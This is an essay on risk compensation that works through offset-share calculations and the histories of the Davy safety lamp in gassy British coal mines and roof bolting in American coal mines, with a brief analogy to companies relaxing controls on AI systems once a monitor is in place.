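# Safety inventions that allowed riskier work: mining, shipping, driving and AI oversight

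## How a safety device can change the risks people take

Offsetting behaviour occurs when a safety measure leads people to take more risks. It is also called risk compensation or the Peltzman effect, after the economist Sam Peltzman, who concluded in 1975 that American car safety rules had not reduced highway deaths. In 1938, Gibson and Crooks had argued that better brakes would not in themselves make driving safer, because a driver soon learns the shorter stopping distance and leaves the same relative margin as before. Smeed accepted in 1949 that motorists would nearly always react in this direction, but saw no reason why the reaction should exactly cancel the gain. The traffic researcher Leonard Evans quotes both in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), a book chapter available on the Science Serving Society website. The same question of how far riskier behaviour offsets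 a safety gain applies to mines that opened gassy coal seams once they had safety lamps, ships that kept up speed in fog once they had radar, and now companies that give AI systems more freedom because a monitor watches them.

Studded tyres grip a slippery road better than plain ones, which lets drivers go faster in winter. In a 1976 Swedish study that Evans describes, Rumar and colleagues measured, without the drivers noticing, how fast cars took a curve on an ordinary highway. Cars with studded tyres went faster than cars without them, but not by enough to use up all the extra grip, so they were still less likely to skid. For any safety device, it would be useful to know how much of the safety improvement is lost to riskier behaviour and who bears the resulting risk.

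### Measuring what is lost

The answer needs a baseline. The engineering effect is the fall in harm a safety measure would bring if nobody changed what they do. The offset share is the fraction of that effect which changed behaviour takes away:

offset share = 1 − (actual reduction ÷ engineering reduction)

Suppose tests indicate that a device should cut deaths per mile by 20 per cent, but the observed cut is 15 per cent. The offset share, which is the fraction of the expected gain that was lost, is 1 − 15/20, or 0.25. A share of 0 means that none of the gain was lost, a share of 1 means that all of it was lost, and a share above 1 means that the device increased deaths per mile.

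Evans writes the same relation as actual change = (1 + f) × engineering change. In the example, 15 = (1 + f) × 20, so f is −0.25, which is the offset share with its sign reversed. He calls f "human behavior feedback" and dislikes the term "risk compensation", partly because it assumes a mechanism nobody has demonstrated and partly because people's reactions can add to the engineering change as well as offset it.

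His own collection of cases supports the second complaint. In an experiment by Evans and Herman, drivers sat in a stationary car and judged the last moment at which they would cross in front of an oncoming one. When stronger acceleration gave them an extra 0.50 seconds of margin, they accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter. They used up about three quarters of the extra time, though the number of crashes need not change in proportion. Painted pedestrian crossings seem to have increased the risk. In a five-year study by Herms, cars hit 177 people in 400 marked crossings and 31 in 400 unmarked ones. Even after allowing for heavier foot traffic on the marked crossings, the risk per pedestrian was about double. Evans regards this as clear evidence of a perverse effect, although a count like this does not fully rule out that the marked crossings were more dangerous to begin with.

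The offset share can also fall below 0 when a measure makes people more careful. Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh (2023) describe two groups of delivery drivers who both met a safety target. The drivers who had picked the target themselves also began using their turn signals and seat belts more, which Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh attribute to the drivers' sense of having chosen.

All these figures are only as reliable as the baseline. Once people are using the device, researchers cannot observe its engineering effect directly and have to estimate it from tests or older crash records. If the true engineering effect in the example were 18 per cent rather than 20, the offset share would be 0.17. If it were 15 per cent, there would be no offsetting behaviour, and the 20 per cent estimate would simply have been too high. Evans thought the uncertainty was generally too large to put specific numbers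 on f, so he sorted his cases into broad ranges.

### Where the gain goes

The most familiar effect of a safety device on risk-taking is that the same user acts more boldly. A lecture summary from UTRC, a transport research centre, gives the example of a driver with better brakes, who may go faster, follow more closely, brake later or pay less attention. A roadside detector can measure speed but not inattention, which is one reason studies that find no change in speed do not settle whether drivers' behaviour has changed.

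A safety gain can also disappear because work expands into places or conditions once closed to it. This increases exposure, the amount of risky activity that takes place, such as tons mined, hours worked or miles driven. In the literature review *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, Vrolix (2006) reports that the economist Orr extended Peltzman's argument in 1982 to include more driving in hazardous weather, more driving while tired or drunk, and a greater willingness to let teenagers drive. Someone who sets out in a snowstorm because the car grips well may drive with great care the whole way but still faces a risk that staying home would have avoided.

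The danger can also move to other people. Drivers who speed up because they have a belt and an airbag give up some of their own protection to save time, but Clemson News' *The safer you feel, the less safely you might behave* points out that they also endanger pedestrians and cyclists, who have no airbag. Wilde, Robertson and Pless, in *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*, debate whether improving one stretch of road leads to more accidents on another. *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation* (1985) suggests that a technical fix for one product's hazard can lull people into taking fewer precautions with other products. In *Redistributing Risk*, the risk analyst Chris Whipple warned that many such shifts are indirect and easy to overlook, and thought they were likely to be even more common where few analysts or members of the public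 are looking.

A study's findings therefore depend on what it measures. The number of driver deaths per mile will reflect bolder driving, but it excludes pedestrian deaths and doesn't show the added deaths that result when people drive more.

### Rates and totals

Total harm is the rate of harm multiplied by exposure, so it can rise even when the rate falls. In a hypothetical coalfield, deaths fall from 10 to 6 per million tons after a new safety device arrives, while output doubles from one million tons to two. The risk per ton falls by 40 per cent, but total deaths rise from 10 to 12. People could correctly call the coalfield safer or deadlier than before, depending on whether they counted deaths per ton or total deaths.

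The offset share also depends on the choice of denominator. If the engineering effect was also 40 per cent, the share measured per ton is 0, because deaths per ton fell by as much as the engineers predicted. Measured on total deaths it is 1.5, because a total that should have fallen by 40 per cent rose by 20. Total deaths exceed their original level once output passes 1.67 million tons. An average can also hide differences between seams. For example, the old seams may now have 4 deaths per million tons and the newly opened ones 8. The average is still 6, but the risk in the old seams has fallen by much more than the average indicates, and the whole increase in deaths comes from the new seams.

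The psychologist Gerald Wilde observed that between 1927 and 1987, American road deaths per kilometre driven fell by a factor of about nine, while deaths per head of population showed no clear trend. The first figure shows whether a given journey became safer, but Wilde thought the second was the one that mattered.

A higher death toll does not necessarily mean that people are worse off. The invented coalfield has two more deaths and produces a million more tons of coal, which may be worth the risk to those who bear it. An article from the Cato Institute gives the standard economic argument that jobs workers see as hazardous have to pay more, and that in a fully functioning market the extra wage is enough to make workers willing to take the risk. By the same reasoning, a driver who uses some of the benefit of better tyres to travel faster has gained, even though the offset share is above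 0.

According to the article, the argument also fails when people are misinformed or when market prices leave out a risk. A miner who believes that a lamp has made explosions impossible will accept too low a wage for going into a gassy seam. A pedestrian endangered by a faster driver gets none of the time saved and isn't paid for the danger. So a larger total can be defensible when informed people choose more activity for themselves, but it is much harder to defend when users misjudge the device or the danger has moved to someone else.

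### The price of risk and the thermostat

There are two theories of how strongly people will react to a safety device. In Peltzman's, as Vrolix describes it, drivers accept a higher risk of death in exchange for more "driving intensity" (speed, thrills, recklessness). A safety device reduces that risk, so drivers would choose more intensity, just as people usually buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

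Suppose that risk is proportional to intensity, and that a device cuts the risk of each unit of intensity by 20 per cent. If drivers respond with 6.25 per cent more intensity, their risk is 0.8 × 1.0625 = 0.85 of what it was, which is the 15 per cent fall of the earlier example. If they respond with 25 per cent more, their risk returns to its original level, and any larger increase puts them in more danger than before. The theory does not predict which of these will happen, because that depends on how much people want the extra speed. Dulisse, in *Methodological issues in testing the hypothesis of risk compensation* (1997), adds that some people may react and others not at all. In his version of the model, which Vrolix also describes, the driver is likely to give up some of the added safety but remain safer than at the start. Theorists have since built comparable models of AI developers.

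Evans objected mostly to the idea that drivers weigh seconds against danger. He found it hard to picture a drunk driver speeding up at night to get home at 1:42 instead of 1:45, and he cited an August survey in Kuwait which found that 30 per cent of people in cars were going nowhere in particular and only wanted the air conditioning. He accepted that models based on this idea offer some insight into why people offset part of a safety gain by taking more risk.

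According to Wilde's much bolder theory, risk homeostasis, people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour until the risk they feel they are running matches it, as a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature. If a road is made safer, drivers will take more chances until they are back at their target, so the long-run offset share is 1. On this view, only measures that change the target can do lasting good, such as rewards for drivers who have not crashed or penalties for unsafe driving. Wilde's favourite evidence came from Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries dropped sharply at first, but accident rates returned to their previous level within a year. This fits Wilde's theory and, equally well, the simpler explanation that people take care when driving is unfamiliar and stop once they are used to it.

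Wilde's theory has drawn harsh criticism. In *Risk homeostasis hypothesis*, O'Neill and Williams, of the American insurers' road safety institute, questioned how the thermostat could work when drivers get no signal of the national death rate that would let them return it to its old level. They also noted that American road deaths per head, Wilde's preferred measure, fell by 26 per cent between 1966 and 1987 and by another 18 per cent by the time they wrote. Evans compared different roads and found that deaths per mile on one class of rural road were more than nine times those on urban motorways, a gap far too wide for drivers to be holding their risk constant as they move between the two.

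Wilde's defenders can reply that the theory concerns the risk people feel, and that any lasting fall in deaths must mean the target has moved. According to Masliah (2018), in *A Primer on Risk Compensation*, the Norwegian researcher Rune Elvik saw this reply as the real problem, because no result could then count against the theory. If accidents stay level, the theory is confirmed, and if they fall, the target must have changed. Hoyes, Stanton and Taylor, in *Risk homeostasis theory*, examined a broader version in which people may restore their risk by behaving differently, switching to another mode of travel or avoiding the risk altogether, but they conceded that this model had little empirical support. When the theory is stated firmly enough to test, its claim that people fully return to a target level of risk is false as a general rule, and there is no good reason to assume an offset share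 of 1 before looking at the data.

### When to expect a reaction

James Hedlund reviewed this debate in a memorial lecture to an injury-prevention conference in New Delhi, and proposed four conditions for offsetting behaviour. Users must notice the safety measure, be affected by it, have a motive to change their behaviour, and be free to change it. He expected little or no reaction if any of these was missing.

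Steel beams inside a car door do not meet the first condition, that users know about the device, because most drivers do not know the beams are there. Evans found no case in which a change invisible to road users had produced a measurable response. A device can affect its user physically, as brakes do by changing how the car responds to the pedal, or mentally, by making the user feel safer. O'Neill and Williams scorned the idea of a risk thermostat, but agreed that better brakes and headlights may lead people to drive faster, since drivers notice the difference at once. They did not expect the same of signposts designed to break away in a crash. Users also need a motive for taking more risk, such as saving time, earning more or enjoying themselves.

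Employers and regulators can alter people's freedom to change their behaviour more easily than they can alter the other conditions. Drivers have a lot of this freedom because, as Vrolix notes, the police do not enforce most traffic laws rigorously. But controls have to cover whichever risky behaviour people would turn to. If a lorry has improved brakes and a speed limiter, its driver cannot go faster but can still follow the car in front more closely.

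Hedlund's conditions help predict whether people will react to a safety measure, but are little help in predicting how much. Vrolix lists refinements by Elvik that address the size of the reaction. Elvik expected more offsetting behaviour where the engineering effect is large, where the measure prevents accidents instead of softening their consequences, and where people were already protecting themselves against the hazard. For example, drivers who slow down for a narrow road can speed up once it is widened.

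## The Davy lamp and the mining of gassy coal seams

Coal seams give off firedamp, an explosive gas that consists mainly of methane. It is lighter than air, usually has no colour or smell, and builds up in badly ventilated mines. Before 1815 most miners worked by candlelight, and according to the Pitt Rivers Museum most explosions started at a candle. Boyd's *Coal Mines Inspection* (1879) quotes an account from 1677 of a Welsh colliery that sent one man down ahead of the others each morning to burn off the gas. He wore wet rags, lay on his belly and pushed a pole with lit candles on the end towards it. John Buddle, the leading colliery manager in the north of England, estimated that fire caused only a quarter of the deaths in large explosions and that the rest were from suffocation by afterdamp, the foul air left behind.

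On 25 May 1812 an explosion at Felling colliery, near Gateshead, killed 92 men and boys. The owners had started on a deeper seam the year before, when the one above it ran out. The disaster led local gentry and clergy to found a society for preventing such accidents, and in 1815 the society asked the chemist Humphry Davy for help (James, 2015, *Safety Underground*). Buddle had already told the society that he could do little more with ventilation. The air in his gassier mines moved at about three feet a second, which supplied at most 7,200 cubic feet a minute, and he did not believe that more machinery would prevent explosions. Where candles were too dangerous, his men used a steel mill, a small wheel that one of them turned against a flint to make sparks for light. Turning the wheel was hard work, the light was feeble, and the sparks could cause an explosion in some mixtures of gas and air.

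### How the gauze stops a flame

Davy found the principle within a few weeks, and *Sir Humphry Davy and the coal miners of the world* (Thomas, 2015) describes his steps. He lit coal gas in narrow tubes and timed the flame, which took a second to travel a foot along a quarter-inch tube. When he narrowed the tube to a seventh of an inch, he could not make the gas explode. Flames also passed less easily through metal tubes than through glass tubes of the same width, which Davy explained by the metal conducting heat away. Burning gas cools as it touches the metal, and if it cools enough it cannot light the gas on the other side. The method worked well against firedamp because firedamp needs more heat to catch fire than coal gas does.

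Wire gauze works like many very short metal tubes side by side. The coarsest gauze that Davy found safe had 625 holes to the square inch. When he wrapped it round an oil lamp, light could get out and air could get in. Firedamp got in too and burned, but the flame stayed inside the gauze. On 9 January 1816 the clergyman John Hodgson, whose parish had buried nearly all the Felling dead, went down Hebburn colliery with others to try the lamps, which worked. Buddle then introduced them in all the gassy collieries under his direction. By June he could tell Davy that his men had used them every day for three months in "every variety of explosive mixture".

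George Stephenson, then the engineer at Killingworth colliery, tested his own lamp underground on 21 October 1815, before Davy presented his first designs to the Royal Society. Stephenson put a glass round the flame and let in air through small holes, mistakenly believing that the burnt air rising from the flame would hold back an explosion. The two men's supporters argued bitterly over who had come first, and both lamps went into use.

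How the lamps behaved in explosive air probably mattered more to the miners. At Killingworth, Stephenson's lamp went out, so a collier using it would have to leave. Davy had meant his own first lamp to go out too, and wrote that this would warn miners to withdraw and ventilate the place. In the gauze lamp the wick went out but the firedamp kept burning inside the cylinder. This gave colliers enough light to stay where they were and keep working, and Buddle's letter suggests that many did.

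### How the lamp failed

Davy himself discovered the lamp's most serious weakness. An air current of six or seven feet a second blew the flame against the gauze and heated the wire until it could ignite the gas outside. He published the danger in 1817, and later versions had shields or a second gauze, but the warning did not spread widely. The Spectator's *Report of the South Shields Committee on Accidents in Coal Mines*, an 1843 review of a local inquiry, quotes a man who, despite spending much of his time among mines, had never heard of the problem until Buddle mentioned it to a parliamentary committee. In 1880 the chairman of a Royal Commission on mine accidents told the government that in explosive air moving faster than six feet a second, an unshielded Davy lamp carried a risk "almost amounting to certainty". According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, an MP read out this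 warning in 1886, after an explosion killed 38 people at Woodend colliery, where the men generally used Davy lamps.

A lamp could easily meet a current that strong. A man walking at three miles an hour covers 4.4 feet a second, so if he walked into the current of three feet a second that Buddle described in 1813, air would strike his lamp at more than seven feet a second. Better ventilation therefore made an unshielded lamp more dangerous wherever gas remained.

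Wear and damage added to the risk. Grace's Guide, a reference site on industrial history, notes that gauze rusted quickly in damp mines and that Stephenson's lamp stopped being safe if its glass broke. A single broken wire in the gauze made a Davy lamp unsafe.

A parliamentary committee that examined mine accidents in 1835 tested every known lamp in a London laboratory, and only one, by Upton and Roberts, passed the explosion tests. Five years later no northern mine had adopted it. When the South Shields committee took it underground, a small amount of gas or a sudden movement of the hand put it out, and its glass soon became smoky. The committee thought that an ordinary miner, irritated by the bad light, would take such risks to keep the lamp burning that it could be more dangerous than a common Davy.

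The Davy lamp also gave poor light. The Engineer's *May 1866 lighting the way for mine safety* reports a suspicion that poor visibility indirectly caused many of the thousand or so mining deaths each year. The dim light also gave miners a reason to open the lamp or go back to a candle. Murray and Silvestre, in *Small-scale technologies and European coal mine safety, 1850–1900*, found that a miner whose lamp went out might have to walk as much as three miles to a lamp room, or could try to relight it where he stood, possibly in gas. Parliament eventually required collieries to lock safety lamps before miners took them to work.

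### Did more miners die?

Some writers have blamed the lamp for increasing the number of deaths. Scientific American's *English Mine Explosions*, a nineteenth-century article, claimed that explosions had greatly increased since the lamp's introduction and attributed this to the colliers' ignorance and carelessness. Grace's Guide also states that accidents rose, but says this was because the lamp encouraged owners to reopen mines they had closed as too dangerous.

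The best early witness is Buddle, who was among the first to use the lamp. In *Evidence of J. Buddle before the Select Committee*, he told the House of Lords in 1829 that he thought the lamp had reduced explosions of the kind he had been describing. But he had also compared deaths before and after the lamp over the previous 34 years, slightly less than half of them with the lamp, and found the loss of life "nearly about the same". He said owners were now working much more dangerous mines, which "we could not have possibly worked without it". Some collieries had opened or reopened because of the lamp, and they were producing the best coal. Boyd reports Buddle as saying that the loss of life was greater than before, which is stronger than the wording in the transcript. Buddle managed collieries, so he had some reason to blame the seams for the deaths instead of the management, though he was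 also admitting that the owners had chosen to work those seams.

The usual figures come from the 1835 committee. Boyd reports them as 447 deaths in the 18 years before the lamp and 538 in the 18 years after it, an increase of 20 per cent. The committee attributed the rise to greater output, more extensive workings and the opening of gassier seams. But it admitted that it had failed to get accurate information on deaths. The returns from the coal districts were defective, and many counties sent none.

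The committee's figures are inconsistent. Boyd also gives its estimate of 954 deaths in the 25 years before 1835. The two 18-year counts, 447 and 538, add up to 985 deaths over about 36 years, so if all these figures covered the same accidents, only 31 people would have died in the first 11 years or so. Yet explosions at Hebburn and Oxclose killed 73 in 1805 alone. The figures must differ in the places or kinds of accident they include, so the two 18-year counts are not reliable as a complete record of mining deaths.

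Even if both 18-year counts cover the same area, the earlier one probably misses more deaths. Colliery owners had long suppressed inquiries into accidents, and inquests became common only from about 1814, after the Sunderland society complained to magistrates. Recording therefore improved at almost the same time as the lamp arrived, which would have made deaths appear to rise even if they had not. A few large explosions also dominate the totals. The two periods differ by 91 deaths, one fewer than the explosion at Felling caused.

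### Deaths per ton

Output also grew. Boyd puts the United Kingdom's coal production at 10 million tons in 1800 and 15 million in 1816, and Murray and Silvestre give a British figure of 50 million for 1850. If output averaged 12.5 million tons a year in the first period and stayed at 15 million after 1816, it rose by 20 per cent, the same as deaths. Any growth after 1816 means that deaths per ton fell. If output grew steadily towards the 1850 figure, it averaged about 21 million tons a year over the 18 years of the second period.

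| | 18 years before the lamp | 18 years after |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths counted | 447 | 538 |
| Deaths counted per year | 24.8 | 29.9 |
| Average yearly output (rough estimate) | 12.5 million tons | 21 million tons |
| Deaths counted per million tons | 1.99 | 1.42 |

On these assumptions, the death toll rose by 20 per cent while deaths per ton fell by 28 per cent. The deaths-per-ton figures for both periods are too low, because they are based on an incomplete count of deaths but the whole country's output. The fall may also be overstated. If most of the recorded deaths happened in the north-east, they should be divided by that region's output, which was growing more slowly than output from newer coalfields elsewhere.

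James avoids this mismatch by using deaths per million tons for the north-east only. He describes a rate that rose steeply before 1815, fell just as steeply afterwards and then declined gradually, with an interruption in 1844. This is good evidence against the claim that the lamp made each ton of coal more deadly to mine. It is weaker evidence of how much the lamp helped, because some of the drop may be a return to normal after some unusually bad years, including 1812. James doesn't give the numbers behind the curve, so we can't get a more exact figure from it than from the table.

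For a miner, deaths per worker matter more than deaths per ton. Buddle estimated that the Tyne and Wear collieries employed about 21,000 people in 1829, but without a similar headcount from before the lamp, we cannot tell how the risk of a year's work changed.

The offset share is just as uncertain, since no one knows how many deaths the lamp would have prevented if owners had kept to their old workings. If it would have cut deaths by half, a 28 per cent fall in deaths per ton implies an offset share of 1 − 28/50, or 0.44. If it would have cut them by 30 per cent, the share is 0.07. The share is above 1 in either case if it is measured on total deaths, but that calculation treats all the additional coal as a consequence of the lamp. Output had already risen by half between 1800 and 1816, and canals and steam power would have kept it rising without the lamp. The calculation should include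 only the coal that owners mined because they had the lamp. Buddle was sure that there was a lot of it but did not say how much.

### Gassier seams, bad air and candles

The lamp led to bolder mining. The Royal Commission on Children in the Mines' *A Few Words on the Nature and Utility* reproduces an 1842 pamphlet for colliers, which describes firedamp as "an almost insurmountable obstacle" to many collieries until Davy's invention. Owners also used the lamp to take more coal from old workings. Miners had traditionally left large pillars of coal to hold up the roof, and Buddle told the Lords that they could not have removed these pillars without the lamp. Buddle also thought the Bensham seam at Wallsend was workable only with the lamp. An explosion there killed 52 people in 1821, but the owners kept working the seam, and another explosion killed 102 in June 1835, while the parliamentary committee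 was sitting. The coroner told the jury that it was not their business to decide whether work in the seam should continue.

The lamp is harder to blame for deeper mining. Felling had moved to a lower seam in 1811 because the upper one was exhausted, and other owners would eventually have faced the same choice. Some would no doubt have mined deeper seams by the light of candles and steel mills. If so, the lamp saved lives in those pits, even though they were more dangerous than the ones they replaced.

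Residents of South Shields formed a committee after an explosion in 1839 killed 51 people at the nearby St Hilda pit. Its members spent three years visiting mines and testing equipment. They concluded that owners had relied on lamps "beyond all reasonable bounds" and comparatively neglected ventilation, which they considered far more important. To save the cost of extra shafts, one colliery ventilated at least 70 miles of passages through a single pit less than 14 feet across. Children often operated the doors that directed the air. In 1826 an eight-year-old at Jarrow left one open, and gas built up and exploded, killing 34 people.

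The committee had no group of similar mines without lamps for comparison, and ventilation had certainly improved. In 1829 Buddle called for 18,000 cubic feet of air a minute in one of his collieries, more than twice what he had considered sufficient in 1813. But workings were also becoming longer and gassier, so a mine could have much more air than before and still not have enough. If the lamp made owners feel able to put off sinking another shaft, this was also offsetting behaviour, even though no miner had acted recklessly.

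Other explosions happened because people did not use the lamp. The 1835 committee thought owners should make the lamp compulsory in some mines where men still worked with ordinary lights, though it did not recommend a law. In 1838 and 1839, two Cumberland pits blew up because someone had done the safety check with a naked flame. Such deaths belong in any count of mining accidents after 1816, but counting them against the lamp, which did not cause them, makes it look worse than it was.

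The explosion that interrupted James's declining curve killed 95 men and boys at Haswell, in County Durham, on 28 September 1844. The government sent Michael Faraday, who had helped Davy build the lamp, and the geologist Charles Lyell to investigate. According to *How Does It Explode?* (Murray and Silvestre, 2021), they found the ventilation excellent and suspected that someone had dropped and broken a safety lamp, which lit a small pocket of firedamp. The blast threw up coal dust from the floor, and the dust caught fire and spread the explosion. There was other carelessness at the mine. James tells how Faraday found he was sitting on a bag of gunpowder while someone nearby was using a naked candle. He and Lyell recommended drawing off the gas through special conduits and giving miners a better education, but the proposals were expensive and the government quietly dropped them.

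Most engineers ignored the finding about coal dust for decades. Ventilation made the problem worse, because the stronger air currents that carried away firedamp also spread fine dust through dry mines. In 1906 a dust explosion killed about 1,100 miners at Courrières, a colliery in northern France with a reputation for being extremely safe.

### Better lamps and fans, 1850 to 1900

In the later nineteenth century, mining expanded into more difficult coal and still generally became safer. Murray and Silvestre compared five European coal producers and found that the risk of a fatal accident fell by 50 to 75 per cent everywhere except Prussia. In Britain it fell from 41.7 deaths per 10,000 workers in 1854 to 12.0 in 1903, and in Belgium from 21.8 in 1851 to 10.7 in 1902. Meanwhile the mines were getting deeper. The average depth near Mons, in Belgium, increased from 361 metres to 437 in the ten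 years after 1856, and the deepest French mine went from 630 metres in 1873 to more than 800 by 1895. In Prussia, where output grew very fast, the death rate rose by two-thirds between mid-century and 1870 and did not begin to fall until the 1880s.

Total deaths changed much more slowly. The Engineer put deaths in Britain in 1866 at about 1,000 a year. By 1900 the country was mining 229 million tons of coal a year, which implies about 1,000 deaths at the output per worker and death rate of 1903. France had 169 deaths in 1885 and about the same number at the turn of the century, when it had two-thirds more miners. However, deaths in firedamp explosions there had fallen by three-quarters.

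Murray and Silvestre attribute much of the improvement to small inventions. In 1868 about 60 per cent of the safety lamps in Britain were still variants of Davy's, 30 per cent were Stephenson's, and 10 per cent followed a design by William Clanny, a Sunderland doctor. None of these suited strong currents of air. The Belgian engineer Mathieu-Louis Mueseler designed a heavier lamp that gave more light and could withstand a slight breeze, and Belgium made it compulsory in 1851. In France, Jean-Baptiste Marsaut built one that stayed lit in both still and moving air. Large mechanical fans replaced the furnaces that had drawn air through the mines, and the number of fans in the Ruhr rose from 20 in 1871 to 316 in 1900. Chemists developed explosives that burned at a low enough temperature to avoid igniting firedamp. By the end of the 1890s firedamp and dust explosions were killing very few miners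 in any of the five countries, even though the mines were deeper.

The statistical part of the study deals only with fans. Murray and Silvestre used ventilation figures for France from 1880 to 1899 and for the Ruhr from 1867 to 1900, with the Ruhr representing all of Prussia. They compared the number of fans with deaths per 10,000 workers, allowing for coal prices, output, changes in the law and the passage of time. More fans were associated with fewer deaths from firedamp explosions. The number of fans had no clear connection with deaths from roof falls, as one would expect if better ventilation was the reason for fewer explosion deaths. Because owners might buy a fan in response to an explosion, Murray and Silvestre also compared deaths with the number of fans in the previous year and got much the same result.

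Murray and Silvestre could not run the same test for lamps because they found no comparable figures on which mines used which kind. Their case for lamps rests on engineers' reports, the timing, and a historian of Belgian mining who gave the Mueseler lamp much of the credit for the decline there. They also lacked the data to tell whether French and German miners had become less willing to relight their lamps in gas, so they could not measure offsetting behaviour. They found more deaths where output was higher, possibly because Prussian mines took on temporary workers when trade was good, and these men made more mistakes.

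Scholars disagree about how much government inspectors contributed. The historian Oliver MacDonagh thought they had reduced explosions, which an inspector can prevent, while roof falls continued to kill. Murray and Silvestre reply that effective inspection in Britain probably started only in 1872, when the overall death rate had already dropped by more than half, and that deaths from roof falls were declining as well. In their data, deaths from roof falls also declined after a stricter Prussian law of 1892, which suggests inspectors could help with hazards that were easy to see. Their results for France were inconsistent.

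### Who chose the risk, and who bore it

Owners decided which seams to open, how many shafts to sink and when to return to a pit that had exploded. They risked their money, since a new pit could cost £30,000 and Buddle said that no one would insure a colliery. But most of those who died were men and boys working underground, and four of those killed at Felling were under ten years old.

Miners did choose to open their lamps and relight them in gas, and they preferred candles. The pamphlet of 1842 complains of their indifference to firedamp. Scientific American had these acts in mind when it blamed careless colliers. But the South Shields committee, which had watched the same men at work, concluded that "the fault is in the system, not in the officers and men."

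Buddle's evidence to the Lords makes it hard to believe that miners accepted the more dangerous seams in return for higher pay. He said that colliers could earn five shillings a day when there was work, but that there was not enough of it, and that their minimum was 14 shillings a week. Men in that position could not easily turn down a gassy pit. The mines that the lamp had opened gave them jobs and gave the public coal, but the miners had little say over how safely the owners ran those mines. After Haswell, the jury returned a verdict of accident, so the owners owed the families no compensation. The following March, 3,000 Durham colliers petitioned Parliament about bad ventilation, according to Hansard.

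Miners were still using Davy and Stephenson lamps in the 1880s, when the Royal Commission on mine accidents stressed how unsafe they were, according to the Science Museum Group's *Safety lamp*. After the Woodend explosion, the Home Secretary told MPs that he would send mine owners a circular and have inspectors insist on replacing lamps where conditions made them dangerous. He would not prescribe a particular lamp, because Parliament might later prefer a different one and the owners would have wasted their money.

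## Roof bolts in American coal mines

In 1948, falls from the roof and the coal face killed 508 American coal miners, just over half of all who died in the mines that year, while explosions of gas or dust killed 46, according to the Mine Safety and Health Administration's *Injury Experience in Coal Mining, 1976* (1978). Around the same time, coal companies began replacing their timber props with steel roof bolts. The fullest account of the change is Christopher Mark's *The Introduction of Roof Bolting to U.S. Underground Coal Mines (1948-1960)*, written at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. Mark found that a miner was more likely to die in a roof fall in 1960 than in 1948, although officials had expected bolts to cut roof-fall deaths dramatically.

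### How a bolt holds up a roof

A roof bolt is a steel rod, usually three to six feet long and up to an inch thick, that miners insert into a hole drilled upwards into the roof. It strengthens the rock so that the rock helps to hold itself up, whereas a timber prop stands on the floor and carries rock that has already given way. In early versions, an anchor gripped the rock at the top of the hole, and miners tightened the bolt between the anchor and the bolt's head. If a strong layer such as limestone is within reach, the bolts hang the weak rock below from it. Otherwise they have to tie the weak layers together into a beam, which is harder, especially across a wide opening.

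Where the roof was weak, posts stood two and a half to five feet apart and got in the way of machines. Machines loaded less than a tenth of underground coal in 1930 and nearly two-thirds in 1948. Some crews left out the posts nearest the face, and machines knocked others down, which killed 14 people in 1946. The rubber-tyred shuttle cars that arrived in the late 1930s needed the full width of the passage, so mines held up the roof with crossbars instead. The widest span without a post grew from about 10 feet to 20 or more before coal mines had bolts.

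Bolts left the floor clear, and crews could set them within inches of the face. The US Bureau of Mines decided in 1947 to promote them as a way to prevent accidents, as its engineer Edward Thomas recorded in *Suggestions For Inspection Of Roof Bolt Installations* (1951). The Bureau could not compel anyone to use them, so it also advertised wider rooms, faster haulage and 15 to 50 per cent less time to load the coal from a working place. Like the safety lamp, bolts also kept difficult mines open. Zeigler No. 3, an Illinois mine with 28 feet of soft claystone above the coal, was close to shutting because of its timber costs. After three months of bolting, its output per worker had risen by 37 per cent and it had fewer accidents.

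Early results from other mines were just as good. In five West Virginia mines, crews working under bolts produced over two million tons with no deaths and four lost-time injuries. Over a similar period with timber, they had two deaths and 71 such injuries. A steel company's five Alabama coal mines produced 66 million tons in five years, 19 per cent of it under bolts. Roof falls there killed 49 people, but only one of the deaths involved bolts. At the death rate for the rest of the coal, the bolted share would have had about 11 deaths. Young (1954) notes in *Roof Bolting In Alabama Coal Mines And Iron-Ore Mines* that the first mines the company bolted had some of the worst roof in the state, so it had not begun with easy places. However, a count of deaths involving bolts may leave out people who died in bolted sections but ahead of the last bolt.

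In October 1949, after one man died, Pennsylvania's Secretary of Mines, Richard Maize, ordered operators to stop using bolts without the usual timber supports. The operators objected, and the state began to issue permits. One permit required a bolt every four feet in each direction and restricted work beyond the supports. By 1954 the state's inspectors had found no serious or fatal roof-fall accidents under 885 miles of bolted roof.

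### Deaths per hour and per ton

Bolting spread quickly. By 1957 more than half of the bituminous coal (the main American kind) mined underground came from under bolted roof. Coal Age (2012) puts the share of production at more than 60 per cent by 1961. The table divides the Mine Safety and Health Administration's yearly counts of deaths from roof and face falls by the hours miners worked and by the tons they produced.

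| Year | Deaths | Deaths per million hours | Deaths per million tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 508 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| 1949 | 311 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| 1950 | 348 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| 1951 | 327 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| 1952 | 264 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| 1953 | 263 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 1954 | 204 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 1955 | 217 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| 1956 | 239 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 1957 | 228 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 1958 | 176 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
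| 1959 | 153 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| 1960 | 163 | 0.58 | 0.37 |

Deaths fell by about two-thirds between 1948 and 1960, but so did the hours worked. Miners produced more than twice as much coal per hour in 1960 as in 1948, so deaths per ton fell by half while the risk per hour stayed about the same. The hours and tons include surface mines, where there is no roof to fall. Surface mining was growing, so the risk per hour underground probably rose by more than the table shows.

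In 1954 the Bureau estimated that the death rate in timbered sections was five and a half times the rate in bolted ones. If bolts explained the whole difference, they cut deaths by 82 per cent where miners used them. Deaths across the industry should then have been about 41 per cent lower by 1957, when half the coal came from under bolts. Compared with 1948, deaths were only 1 per cent lower per hour but 43 per cent lower per ton. The offset share, meaning the fraction of the expected reduction that did not occur, is therefore almost 1 per hour and about 0 per ton.

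Neither result isolates offsetting behaviour. The calculation per hour counts everything else that made mining more dangerous as a reaction to bolts, and the calculation per ton counts every gain in productivity as a safety benefit. The 82 per cent is probably too high, because it comes from years when many mines were still trying out bolts under close supervision.

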